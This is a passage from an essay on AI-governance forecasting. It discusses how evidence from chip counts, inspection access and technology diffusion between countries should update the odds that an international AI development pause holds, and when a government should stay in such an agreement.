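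Some warning signs come from outside the inspections, such as evidence that Chinese companies are becoming less dependent on American methods. Gan's main example assumes that 81% of the trailing country's initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader. If that share were 61%, with the same six-month lag and more research of its own, cooperation could hold only until month 8.0 instead of month 18.9. Such evidence should therefore lower the estimated chance that a pause with growing chip stocks would hold. The effect would probably be smaller if the stock were frozen.

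Most signs of this kind should change the probabilities of the three branches much more than they change the baseline. We can learn a lot from a chip count about whether a country is cheating, but very little about how hard alignment is.

Forecasters can guard against explaining evidence away by writing down in advance how they would update on it. McCaslin and colleagues use conditional pairs on Metaculus, which ask people how likely near-extinction from AI by 2100 would be if each of four early indicators did or did not occur. The same format would work for chip counts and inspection access. Sarma and colleagues recommend that decision-makers set explicit, observable triggers for reassessment, and warn that yearly reviews may be too slow if AI advances quickly. Under a cap, a trigger might be a shortfall of 10,000 H100s or a refusal of access lasting more than 30 days.

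Even if the forecast rises to 40%, a government would do better to stay in the agreement and press for access, unless it expects the risk inside the agreement to rise above 45%. That is the risk in this example if a government leaves, because leaving causes an open breakdown. Leaving can't restore the 40% baseline, which describes a world in which nobody signed.
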